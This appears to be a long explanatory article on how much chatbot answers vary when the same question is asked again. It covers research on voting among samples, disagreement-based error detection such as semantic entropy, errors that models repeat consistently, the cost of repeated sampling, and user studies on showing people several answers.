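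Models changed their advice more often when recommending cancer treatment. *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* describes a test in which models gave recommendations four times for each of 107 cases of cancer of the liver, pancreas or bile ducts. On average, a repeat differed from the first recommendation in 30.2% of cases for GPT-4o, 28.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 22.7% for GPT-5.2 and 12.8% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro, the most consistent model, matched the hospital team's decision in 67.3% of cases, compared with 72.9% for GPT-4o, the least consistent. The gap is small, but it gives no sign that consistency brought better advice.

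When a chatbot answers the same question again, the sources it cites can change more than its advice. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) submitted 50 patients' questions three times each to ChatGPT and to OpenAI's interface for developers in April 2026. They measured overlap as the number of items two replies share divided by the number that appear in either. For example, two replies that each cite five pages and share two of them overlap by 2/8, or 25%. With GPT-5.4 and web search, repeated replies overlapped by 17% to 18% in the pages they cited, but by about 62% in the diagnoses, tests and other clinical concepts they mentioned. Someone who checks an answer by following its links may therefore read different pages from another person who asked the same question.

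### When the question has no fixed set of answers

For longer answers, researchers first have to decide what counts as a difference. Wording is too strict a test, since it almost always changes.

Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, gave eight models 100 customer comments and asked for the main reasons for the feedback, the biggest complaints and the most wanted features. They ran each question ten times and compared the themes listed in different runs. Their measure, theme churn, is 0 if two runs list the same themes and 1 if they have none in common. Two lists of five themes that share two have a churn of 0.6. Average churn ranged from 0.62 for Claude Fable 5 to 0.88 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 0.71. A company that asked twice for its customers' top complaints could get two largely different lists from the same comments.

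The figures depend heavily on how the software matches themes with different names. In a second set of runs with Fable 5, Bagal and colleagues measured a churn of 0.55 with their usual rule, 0.36 with a looser one and 0.81 with a stricter one. Some of the change was probably only in the themes' names, but a good deal remained even under the loosest rule.

Shopping advice also varies. Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query* describes a test by the research company SparkToro that found less than a 1-in-100 chance that ChatGPT or Google's AI search would give the same list of brands twice. As with café names, a different list isn't necessarily worse. But a user who sees only one list may think it contains the best brands, when another run would have named others.

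A broader measure of similarity can make answers look nearly identical. Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026), in *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*, asked 15 questions about bird flu 30 times each. Software turned every answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared the lists. The average similarity was between 0.93 and 0.97 out of 1. These scores are a little less impressive than they look, because two answers with no measured similarity would score 0.5. Answers about the same subject also tend to score highly even if they differ on an important detail. The chatbots gave broadly similar answers each time, but a patient could still get different advice on the point they had asked about.

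### Has the variation shrunk?

On questions with only a few possible answers, newer models seem to be somewhat more consistent. In the Washington State study, the share of hypotheses that got the same verdict all ten times rose from 80.2% with GPT-3.5 to 86.8% with GPT-5 mini. GPT-5.2 changed its cancer recommendations less often than GPT-4o did. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 is also much newer than GPT-4o and was barely more consistent. Consistency can differ as much between companies as between generations of models.

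In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released over 24 months as agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks rather than just answer questions. The agents' reliability scores improved much less than their accuracy. The reliability score combines consistency between runs with other qualities, such as whether an agent can predict its own failures. One part measures how consistently an agent succeeds or fails at a task. An agent that succeeds in a share *p* of its attempts gets (2*p* − 1)² for that task. One that succeeds half the time gets 0, while one that always fails gets 1, the same as one that always succeeds.

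The open-ended tests have no earlier results for comparison, so they can't show whether lists and summaries have become more consistent. None of the studies here tested OpenAI's GPT-6 models. It is reasonable to expect a current chatbot to give the same answer most of the time when a question has a few clear options, but much less reasonable to expect the same list twice.

### Taking a vote

Developers can use this variation to improve answers. In 2023, Xuezhi Wang and colleagues proposed a method called self-consistency, in which software generates several responses to the same question, ignores their reasoning and returns the most common final answer. That answer should be right if correct reasoning consistently leads to the same answer while mistakes lead to many different ones.

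In the bridge example, a vote among three samples gives A a majority 78% of the time, B 10% and C 3%. All three samples differ 8% of the time, and the software then has to break the tie. The table's figures are based on breaking ties at random.

| What the user sees | A | B | C | Two users get different answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One sample | 70% | 20% | 10% | 46% |
| The winner among 3 samples | 81% | 13% | 6% | 32% |
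| The winner among 15 samples | 99% | 1% | Less than 1% | 3% |

Some products already work like this, drawing several samples and showing one combined answer, so their users see much less variation than the model produces. With 15 samples behind each answer, a user could ask about the bridge ten times and probably get A every time, although the model gives another year in three samples out of ten. Voting removes nearly all of the errors if A is right, but if B is right it removes nearly all of the correct answers, along with the disagreement that might have made the user suspicious.

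Combining samples doesn't always make the result steadier. There is no simple way to vote on a summary, so software may ask a model to merge several drafts, and that merge is also a random draw. In a similar setup, Bagal and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 analyze 1,000 comments in ten batches and then combine the results. Theme churn was 0.84, compared with 0.77 when the model read all the comments at once. The batches contained different comments, so this wasn't a test of merging repeated samples, but it shows that using more model calls can make the final answer less stable.

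Voting, which means taking the most common of several answers, usually raises accuracy a little. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, drew eight samples per problem from eight openly available models. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, models that reason before answering were right about 95% of the time with one sample, and voting added 1.1 percentage points. Models without that reasoning started lower and gained 3.5 points. In both groups, voting achieved about a quarter of the remaining possible improvement. Althoubi also tested seven methods of giving more weight to samples that seemed more confident. Across 280 combinations of method, model and test, none was significantly better than a plain vote.

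These averages include questions on which voting makes a correct answer less likely. If B is the right year for the bridge, a single sample is correct 20% of the time, but a vote among three is correct only 13% of the time. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) reports that, on 198 hard science problems, voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 57% of the problems for one small model and 66% for another. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34% to 37% and from 27% to 31%, because the gains on a few problems were very large. Both models were wrong most of the time, which is when voting is most likely to reduce accuracy.

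The pattern also appears in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026), which sorts questions by difficulty. Voting helped on easy questions but made no difference or lowered accuracy on hard ones. On one group of science questions, GPT-4.1 nano answered correctly in about 13% of single samples, and voting reduced that by 9 percentage points. Users can rarely tell whether their own question is easy or hard for the model.

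### Using disagreement as a warning

After a vote, the software throws the losing answers away. Two other methods use them to estimate whether an answer is wrong.

SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in 2023, works on long answers. The software takes the reply the user will see, draws more samples and checks whether they support or contradict each sentence in the reply. Suppose one sentence says the bridge has three stone arches and another says it opened in year B. If almost every other sample also mentions three arches, the first sentence gets a low risk score. About 80% of the samples will give a different year, so the second gets a high score. Because the method needs only the text of the answers, it can be used with commercial models whose developers no longer let outsiders see the token probabilities.

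Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar developed in 2023, measures how widely the answers vary in meaning. Entropy measures how unpredictable a draw is. The software first groups the samples by meaning, as with the tomato answers. *HalluScan* (2026) explains that the software uses a language model to test whether each of two answers implies the other, and groups them together only if both do. "Refrigerate them once they are ripe" and "Refrigerate them at any stage" would go in separate groups.

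If a share *p<sub>k</sub>* of the samples falls into group *k*, semantic entropy is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

where the sum runs over all the groups. Suppose that ten samples about the bridge contain seven As, two Bs and one C. The three terms are −0.7 × ln 0.7 = 0.25, −0.2 × ln 0.2 = 0.32 and −0.1 × ln 0.1 = 0.23, so the entropy is about 0.80 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. It would be 0 if all ten gave the same year, and 1.10 if the samples were spread evenly over the three years. Without the grouping, ten differently worded replies would have an entropy of 2.30 even if they all gave the same year.

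*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which compares 16 ways of detecting errors, classes semantic entropy among the methods that need token probabilities, because some versions use those probabilities to weight the samples. The version above only counts the samples in each group, so it works without token probabilities.

Researchers often judge such scores by their AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect risk score has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has 0.5. In Althoubi's tests, the entropy of eight answers had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.88, depending on the model, averaged over three sets of mathematics problems and two multiple-choice exams. Entropy is therefore a fairly good way to separate more doubtful answers from less doubtful ones.

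But a score that sorts answers well on average can still mislead on hard questions. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed 265,000 samples that 53 people on a graduate course had drawn from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples per question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases. Those high-agreement answers were right 52% of the time, compared with 48% for its most common answer overall, so strong agreement barely raised the chance that an answer was right. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini, when asked to reason step by step, was right 58% of the time overall and 72% of the time when its samples agreed strongly.

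The participants wrote their own prompts and didn't record the exact model versions, but Ding repeated part of the test on 48 questions under controlled conditions and again found GPT-4.1 more consistent than the smaller model but no more accurate. The test used 2025 models and questions chosen for their difficulty, so the 48% is not a measure of the error rate in everyday use.

Multiple-choice tests also make agreement look less useful than it might be elsewhere. A model that always prefers the first option will repeat the same answer whether or not it is right. When Ding shuffled the options, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50% to 29%, which suggests that position accounted for part of the agreement. Althoubi estimates that 53% of one small model's correct answers on GPQA Diamond were lucky guesses, which no measure of agreement could be expected to distinguish from wrong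 guesses.

### When every sample makes the same mistake

All of these methods depend on wrong answers varying. If a model has learned a false date as firmly as a true one, every sample will repeat it. The vote will be unanimous, SelfCheckGPT will find no contradiction, and the semantic entropy will be 0.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers to the same question all have the same meaning as the model's wrong greedy answer. They tested semantic entropy separately on self-consistent errors and on errors that varied, using trivia and science questions and four models. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 for errors that varied, but between 0.36 and 0.54 for self-consistent errors, which is near chance and sometimes below it. It can fall below chance because correct answers vary a little, so a wrong answer that never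 changes looks safer than the average correct one.

Estimates of how often models repeat the same wrong answer vary widely, partly because researchers define these errors differently. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, gave identical output in all ten runs for about 12% of its false answers about a set of short texts. This test is strict because a change of wording could be enough to exclude an error. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 2 chose the same wrong option on 77 of 200 medical exam questions, even though the researchers used five different prompt styles. Gemma 2 was the most consistent model in that study and the least accurate.

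The Washington State figures suggest that most of a model's errors can be consistent. GPT-5 mini gave wrong verdicts 20% of the time, and hypotheses it got wrong on all ten attempts account for 13.9 of those 20 percentage points. Asking again, even nine more times, would therefore not have exposed about 70% of its wrong verdicts. For GPT-3.5 the share was about 59%. GPT-5 mini's answers varied less than GPT-3.5's, but the number of hypotheses it always got wrong was the same.

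This probably reflects a bias in the model. Cicek and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini correctly identified only 16.4% of the hypotheses that the original research had failed to support. It tended to call hypotheses true, and this tendency affects every sample in the same way. Consistent errors may be far less common on other subjects than on plausible business hypotheses.

Tan and colleagues compared nine models of different sizes from the Qwen and Llama families. As size increased, errors that changed from one answer to the next became much rarer, but the number of self-consistent errors, where the model repeats the same wrong answer, stayed level or rose slightly. The errors that remain in a larger model may therefore be harder to catch by asking again.

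Reasoning has a similar effect. Althoubi tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, so each model was compared with itself. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the smaller model on GPQA Diamond, the chance rose from 65% to 77%. Reasoning also made the models much more accurate. On average, the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 37% to 14%. A user of a reasoning model will see fewer wrong answers, but a second sample is more likely to repeat any wrong answer they do see.

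Asking a different model may help more than asking the same one again. Tan and colleagues looked at questions to which Qwen2.5-14B repeatedly gave the same wrong answer, and found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. But different models' errors aren't fully independent. In a smaller check, Ding found that GPT and Claude models picked the same wrong options more often than chance would explain. The models probably learned from many of the same texts, so a mistake that is common on the web could show up in the answers of both.

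### What repeated sampling costs

Generating three samples takes roughly three times as much computation as generating one. Rarer answers take more samples to detect. In the bridge example, year C appears in 10% of samples, so a set of three will miss it 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729). A set of ten will miss it 35% of the time, and it takes 29 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A few repeats can show that a model often switches between two answers, but they are a poor way to find out whether it occasionally makes a dangerous mistake.

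Asking a short question repeatedly may add little cost, but the cost grows with the amount of text the model has to read. Bagal and colleagues paid $8.79 for 30 answers about 100 customer comments with Claude Fable 5, or about 29 cents each. With 1,000 comments, each answer cost about $1.71, so asking ten times would cost about $17. With 5,000 comments, 15 attempts cost $143.25 and only nine produced a usable answer.

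Comparing the samples also takes work. Checking a 20-sentence reply against ten other samples requires 200 comparisons. Semantic entropy with ten samples requires up to 90, because the software tests each of the 45 pairs in both directions. *OpenHalDet* found that gathering the evidence for an error detector often uses most of the resources the detector needs, so comparing detectors on accuracy alone can be misleading.

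How much longer the user waits depends on whether the chatbot generates the samples one after another or at the same time. If one answer takes 20 seconds, three in a row take a minute. A company with spare computing capacity can generate all three at once, so the user waits only for the slowest, but the company still pays for all three. Either way, the chatbot can't finish comparing the samples until they are all complete, so it can't show a checked answer word by word as the model writes it.

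Fixing part of the answer in advance may be cheaper for a recurring task. Bagal and colleagues also tested a system that sorts customer comments into lasting categories before anyone asks a question. With Claude Opus 4.8 and 1,000 comments, theme churn fell from 0.77 to 0.10, and 30 answers cost $16.54 instead of $21.82, not counting the initial sorting. The comparison measured only stability, so the system could repeat the same wrong categories every time.

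Software can also save money by stopping early. In a vote among three, it needs the third sample only if the first two disagree, because two matching answers have already won. For the bridge question, this reduces the average number of samples from 3 to 2.46 without changing the result of any vote. The saving is greatest when the model always gives the same answer, so the software does the least checking on errors that the model repeats every time.

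## What do people do when they are shown several answers?

A designer can show several answers on the screen and leave the user to compare them. Someone who asks a yes-or-no question about storing tomatoes might see both a "yes" and a "no", and learn that the chatbot doesn't always give the same advice. They might look the answer up, choose whichever version sounds better, or stop trusting the chatbot. If the answers match, the user might trust them more than they should.

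### One question about Nobel prizes

In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) examined how a chatbot's answers differ before testing this design. In September 2023 they asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) 20 questions that people often get wrong because of a popular misconception. They asked each question twice. After one reply they asked a reworded version of the question, and after the other they asked ChatGPT to confirm its answer. They then compared the replies in pairs and found five types of inconsistency.

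| Type of inconsistency | Example from the replies |
| --- | --- |
| Main answer | One reply names China as the country that spends most on international tourism, and the other names the United States |
| Detail content | Both explain why Americans drink so much coffee, one through present-day habits and the other through colonial history |
| Detail volume | One adds a further point, about the ethical and practical problems of raising a chimpanzee as a child |
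| Detail expansion | Both say gluten-free products lack nutrients, but one adds that they may contain extra sugar and fat |
| Paraphrasing | Both make the same points in different words |

Paraphrasing was the most common type of difference between the answers. A conflict between main answers is the most serious for a factual question. Lee and colleagues built their experiment around these two types.

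The researchers used a single question: which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science? Only about a fifth of people in a pilot study knew or guessed that it was the United Kingdom. ChatGPT generated one passage with the right answer and one that named Germany. The researchers edited both passages to make parallel points about universities and research institutes, then made three differently worded versions of each.

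The 252 participants, from the US and the UK, gave their own answer before reading one, two or three passages. They then answered three questions about what they had read, without searching for information, and rated the AI's capacity on a seven-point scale. The researchers used every possible sequence of right and wrong passages, which gave two arrangements for one passage, four for two and eight for three. Eighteen people saw each of the 14.

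People who read conflicting passages rated the AI lower, by an estimated 0.16 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.23 to −0.09). This is a small drop compared with how widely the ratings varied. Conflict also raised comprehension by an estimated 0.13 standard deviations. The gain was statistically significant for people who read two passages (+0.11) but not for those who read three. Lee and colleagues suggest that three passages were tiring to compare and that many people went with the majority. One participant felt confident "because Germany came out twice out of the three".

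The evidence for the gain in comprehension is weaker than the evidence for the drop in ratings. Average scores were similar whether or not the passages conflicted, and the gain appeared only after the researchers adjusted for other factors, including the share of passages that were correct. With two passages, no adjustment can separate the effect of conflict from the effect of seeing only one correct passage, because a conflicting pair always contains exactly one and a matching pair contains two or none.

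Lee and colleagues also resampled their data to estimate comprehension with models that are right 50% to 98% of the time. Two passages led to better comprehension than one at every accuracy level, and the advantage grew as the model became more accurate. If conflict between the passages caused this advantage, it should have shrunk, because a very accurate model rarely gives conflicting answers. At the top of the range, the estimate depends mainly on 18 people who read two correct passages and 18 who read one. The advantage there may just come from reading the same facts twice, or it may be chance.

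### Understanding a passage and doubting it

Someone can understand two passages about Germany's Nobel prizes and remember every detail, yet miss the errors and believe something false. One of the three comprehension questions asked for the main answer, one for a detail that depended on it, and one for a detail that was the same in every passage. Conflict between passages improved scores on the first two questions but not the third. The researchers seem to have scored the main answer against the truth, so a person who accurately reported what two wrong passages said would have lost the point. The score therefore depends on both how carefully a person read and which passages they happened to receive.

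A better measure of reliance is how many people switched from their own answer to the AI's. Lee and colleagues counted these switches for participants whose first answer differed from the one most of their passages gave.

| Passages | Began wrong and switched to the AI's right answer | Began right and switched to the AI's wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 11 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| Two that agree | 14 of 14 | 7 of 7 |
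| Three that agree | 11 of 12 | 8 of 9 |
| Three, split two to one | 27 of 38 | 11 of 16 |

When no passages conflicted, 36 of 38 people switched to a right answer and 18 of 19 switched to a wrong one, or 95% in both cases. When the passages split two to one, 71% followed a correct majority and 69% followed a wrong one. Conflict made people more cautious, but about equally so whether the majority was right or wrong. Five people kept a right answer when the majority was wrong, while 11 kept a wrong answer when the majority was right.

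These groups are small, so the true rates could be some way from 70%. The table also has no row for two conflicting passages, because a tie has no majority to follow. Lee and colleagues recommend showing two answers when a model is less than about 90% accurate, but their figures on switching can't show whether people would do better when those two answers conflict, which is the case the recommendation depends on.

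The study used only one question, so the results might also depend on what people thought about British and German science, particularly as some of the participants lived in Britain. Because the researchers edited the passages, the wrong ones were as coherent as the right ones. A real chatbot's wrong answer might include details that don't fit it, which could give readers a clue that it is wrong.

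The experiment also used equal numbers of right and wrong passages, so three matching passages were as likely to be wrong as right. On many everyday questions, a chatbot's matching answers are right more than half the time. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people follow agreement without much question, but it can't show how often this would harm them.

### Ten answers from GPT-4

In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman, 2025), 19 people at Harvard University read unedited GPT-4 answers. Nearly all were graduate students, many in computer science. Each person worked on one of four questions: who invented the lightbulb, a logic puzzle, whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn and why, or how a senior engineer can best balance work and life. They answered it alone, then again with the help of one GPT-4 answer, ten answers,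 and another ten in which the software highlighted similar sentences in the same color. Half saw the single answer first and half saw it last.

After each round, participants filled in questionnaires about their workload, their trust in the system and how human-like it seemed. The number of answers had no statistically significant effect on any of these. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The design also made a difference harder to find because each person kept the same question throughout. When they rated the single answer, half of them had already read 20 answers to that question and knew how much the answers could vary.

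The interviews are more useful because they show how people interpreted the variation. Some treated agreement between the answers as proof. A participant who kept getting the same main answer about Jupiter said, "I wouldn't even check Google." Another saw ten samples but still didn't recognize the randomness, and thought the consistency meant that the model might be drawing on a reliable source or database. Many Americans also chose this belief in the Searchlight survey.

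Others trusted the model less after seeing conflicting answers to the logic puzzle, as a designer would hope. One said a single answer would have been easier to trust, but several different ones suggested the model "has no idea what it's talking about".

But variety also impressed people. One participant thought the range of facts about the lightbulb showed that the model was "really knowledgeable", though they allowed that some of the facts might be false. Another called the varied answers to the puzzle "very lifelike". A third, who had asked for advice, reasoned that a person asked the same question ten times would also give varied answers. None of these explanations attributes the variety to a random draw.

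The puzzle also shows how counting answers can go wrong. Keira is the oldest child in her family and has a brother. Clarissa is the youngest in hers and has a brother, and Olive is the youngest in hers and has a sister. Only Clarissa can have an elder brother. In the set of ten answers that Swoopes and colleagues reproduce, eight begin by naming Keira and two by naming Clarissa, so a reader who went with the majority would be wrong. Two of the eight later say that Clarissa has an elder brother, which contradicts their opening. A reader could still find the right answer in this set by following the reasoning.

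### When agreement persuades and disagreement doesn't

A November 2026 experiment tested how people respond to agreement, with more people and more questions. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards.

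GPT-5.1 gave three separate verdicts on each car, one based on the photographs, one on the technical details and one on both together. Every participant saw the combined verdict for 16 cars, and half also saw the two partial verdicts. The researchers selected the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time, whether or not the partial verdicts agreed. Agreement between the partial verdicts therefore didn't make the combined verdict more likely to be right.

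| Partial verdicts | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed, but hidden | 70.8% | 62.5% |
| Agreed, and visible | 80.0% | 75.0% |
| Conflicted, but hidden | 68.8% | 53.8% |
| Conflicted, and visible | 69.4% | 53.3% |

When people could see that the partial verdicts agreed, they followed both right and wrong advice more often. Seeing a conflict barely changed their behavior. The rate of following wrong advice is lower in both of the bottom two rows, so the display can't be the cause. Perhaps the errors on those cars were easier to notice.

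Showing the partial verdicts raised the share of correct decisions by about two percentage points, but the rise was not significant. Even a significant rise could have come from people following the AI more often, rather than getting better at detecting its errors, because the AI was right more often than they were. The group with the most information, which saw all the verdicts with an explanation for each, decided correctly 66.9% of the time. They would have scored 75% by accepting every combined verdict.

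Each partial verdict was based on different information, so they weren't repeated samples. That gave participants some reason to treat them as independent opinions. But all of them came from one model, so the same mistaken assumptions could affect the verdicts on both the photographs and the technical details. Two samples of a chatbot's answer to one question are even less independent, so there is even less reason to be reassured when they match.

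It is harder to explain why conflict had no effect here when it made people more cautious in the Nobel experiment. Mishra and colleagues point out that their display never said what a conflict meant, and that participants didn't learn whether their decisions had been right. Their participants also still had a combined verdict to follow, whereas Lee's had to work out an answer from the passages. Mishra and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Lu and others in which a conflicting second opinion reduced reliance on the first, whether or not the first was correct. Visible conflict didn't lead people to reject wrong advice more selectively in any of these three cases.

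*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. Its 348 participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. They made a first prediction, saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers, and then made a final prediction. Participants were more accurate with three advisers than with one, but five were no better than three. When the advisers strongly agreed, participants relied on them too much, while a single dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to conform. When the advisers were widely divided, participants became confused and used the advice less well.

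These advisers were quite different from samples of a chatbot's answer. Each was a decision tree, a simple program that reaches a prediction through a series of tests on the data, and each was right in exactly 70% of the cases. GPT-4o put the trees' reasons into sentences. The researchers built the trees from different random selections of data and features, so they often made different mistakes, and when one adviser was wrong, there was a fair chance that another was right. A panel of three samples would probably help less with a chatbot that tends to repeat its errors.

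### Contradictions a reader can check

A reader who sees that two answers conflict still doesn't know which one to believe, unless the answers include facts that settle the matter.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. The researchers then asked the participants to try the same questions again with follow-up prompts, such as asking for sources or challenging the answer. Participants submitted the same answer as before in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. One reason they gave for feeling more confident was that ChatGPT had repeated itself.

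Noticing a contradiction sometimes led to a better result. One participant wanted to know whether Tesla launched its first car before or after Dropbox was founded. ChatGPT dated the car to 2008 and later to 2006. The participant noticed the change, checked each fact over three more rounds of questions, and reached the right answer.

In the main experiment, 308 US adults answered eight difficult questions with two options each. They had help from a fictional AI called Theta, whose replies the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT and another AI service. Half the replies were wrong. Some came with an explanation, and 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. For example, one reply said that more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but then gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes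 Brazil's share roughly half.

Participants agreed with a wrong answer 83.3% of the time when its explanation was consistent, 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, and about 73% of the time when there was no explanation. A contradiction therefore did little more than cancel the extra agreement that an explanation produced. Participants still usually agreed with the wrong answer, even though the reply about Brazil contained the figures they needed to reject it.

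None of the explanations for right answers contradicted themselves, so the experiment can't show whether contradictions would also have put people off right answers. The result is also based on only three questions, and the errors in the answers to them might have been easier to spot for other reasons.

Kim and colleagues found clearer evidence that people detected errors when replies included links to sources. In replies without an explanation, links reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% and increased agreement with right ones from 67.2% to 73.4%. The experiments with several answers did not produce this pattern, which appeared here even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. Those who did open the links could use the sources to find out which answer was right, whereas a second sample from the same model may only give people another claim to check.

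### Descriptions for people who can't see the picture

For some users, a second answer may be the only practical way to check the first. Blind people use AI tools to describe photographs, product labels and charts, and they often can't compare the description with the image. Many already put the same picture through several apps and look for differences. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, built a tool that automates this.

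The tool collected nine descriptions of each image, three each from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It merged them into a single description that included the alternatives, such as a table with a marble, glass or wood top. It also produced a summary of what the descriptions agreed on, where they conflicted and what only one of them mentioned. In the summary for a photograph of a living room, the main piece of furniture was a bed according to Claude and an armchair or a couch according to Gemini.

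Fifteen blind and low-vision people each examined nine images. For three they got one description, for three a list of all nine descriptions, and for three the merged versions. They had up to four minutes per image to point out anything unreliable. The researchers, who could see the images, then checked what participants had flagged.

| What participants flagged | One description | List of nine | Merged versions |
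| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claims that were wrong | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Claims that the image couldn't confirm | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| False alarms | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Opinions | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| Irrelevant comments | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 24 | 101 | 118 |

Chen and colleagues report that their merged versions led people to identify 4.9 times as many unreliable claims. That figure compares the totals, 118 and 24, so it includes false alarms. The rise in wrong claims caught, from 7 to 63, is more telling. False alarms rose less, from 5 to 13. People flagged far more without becoming less accurate. Leaving out opinions and irrelevant comments, 78% of what they flagged was justified with one description, 80% with the list and 88% with the merged versions.

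Among the experiments here, this is the best evidence that seeing several answers helps people find errors, but some of the increase was almost inevitable because nine descriptions contain more claims than one, and so more errors to find. Chen and colleagues didn't report how many errors each version contained, or how many correct claims people could have flagged by mistake, so readers can't calculate the share of errors that participants caught. They also chose difficult images and told participants to look for problems. Someone who just wants to know what's in a bottle may read less suspiciously.

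Because three companies' models wrote the descriptions, the tool could reveal errors that repeated questions to a single chatbot would miss. When participants saw several descriptions, inconsistency was the reason for at least 94% of their flags. When they saw only one, the most common reason was a lack of detail, which is weak evidence of whether a description is true.

Participants also trusted the descriptions less when they saw more than one. On a seven-point scale, they rated reliability at 5.8 with one description, 4.8 with the list and 3.9 with the merged versions. The images were chosen to cause errors, so lower trust was probably appropriate, but with easy images the same display might make people doubt good descriptions. Even so, 14 of the 15 participants preferred the variations to a single description, and 11 ranked the summary as their favorite format.

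### Making dozens of answers readable

Google's Bard, renamed Gemini in February 2024, was an early chatbot for the general public that offered several versions of an answer. Swoopes and colleagues note that it could return three responses at once, while competing products typically returned one. Three drafts were few enough to read in full, but they give only a rough idea of an output distribution, and people need some help from the software to read dozens.

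For *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale* (2024), Gero, Swoopes and colleagues interviewed eight people who worked with language models, including doctors, company founders and artists. Many pasted answers into spreadsheets to compare them, and one founder printed out a thousand and read them all. The researchers then designed displays that show the full text of every answer but highlight exact matches, unusual words, or sentences that play a similar role in different answers. One layout puts sentences with similar roles next to each other, so a reader can compare the moment when a lost object turns up in ten versions of a story.

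They tested the displays with 24 people, who used between 9 and 50 answers to rewrite an email or compare models, and in eight case studies of participants' own projects. Participants could do tasks they had previously considered too difficult, such as choosing a tone, finding ideas or seeing how two models differ, but none of these tasks required them to tell true answers from false ones. Swoopes and colleagues used the same sentence highlighting for one of their sets of ten answers, and it made no measurable difference to how demanding participants found the work.

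*Beyond One Output* (Reif, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more radical display, a diagram that draws each answer as a path from left to right and merges the paths wherever the answers use the same or similar words. A thick path shows what most answers have in common, and branches show where they differ. When the researchers asked a model to invent a historical figure, the diagram made it obvious that most of the characters were called Elara.

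The team designed the tool around interviews with 13 researchers who used language models in their work. One had recruited her husband and a graduate student to run the same prompts hundreds of times in ChatGPT to look for rare behavior. The team evaluated the tool with crowdworkers instead, who compared the diagram with a plain list of the same answers in three experiments. All the texts were descriptions of monsters or places for a fantasy game.

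Participants were 12 percentage points more accurate with the diagram than with the list when judging which of two sets of answers was more varied. They did better with the list on questions about the content of 20 answers, such as which name came up most often (by about 6 points), and on identifying how the answers to two different prompts differed (by 10 points). The first comparison leaves out 11 of 47 people and the second leaves out 18 of 44, because they ran out of time on one of the displays. Those who remained may have been quicker or more comfortable with the task than most.

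The diagram helps people see that answers vary. But to find an error, someone checking a factual answer needs to know what the answers disagree about, and the plain list worked better for that kind of detail. Most participants liked the idea of having both.

Reif and colleagues also cite the Harvard study as showing that single answers encourage undue trust and that several answers help people understand how a model works. The study's interviews give these claims some support, but its questionnaires showed no significant effect, and a few participants took the variety as a sign of knowledge or humanity.

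### When a second answer is worth reading

Suppose a user asks 100 factual questions and sees two sampled answers to each. In 70 cases both are right, in 10 both give the same wrong answer, and in 20 one is right and the other wrong. With only one sample per question, the user would get 80 right answers on average.

A user who can't tell which of two conflicting answers is right and picks one by its style will get about 10 of the 20 conflicts right. That makes 80 right in total, so reading the second set of answers has gained them nothing. If they look up every conflict in a reliable source, they will get 90 right after only 20 searches. In both cases they will still be wrong about the 10 errors that the chatbot repeated, and they may hold those beliefs more firmly because a second answer seemed to confirm them.

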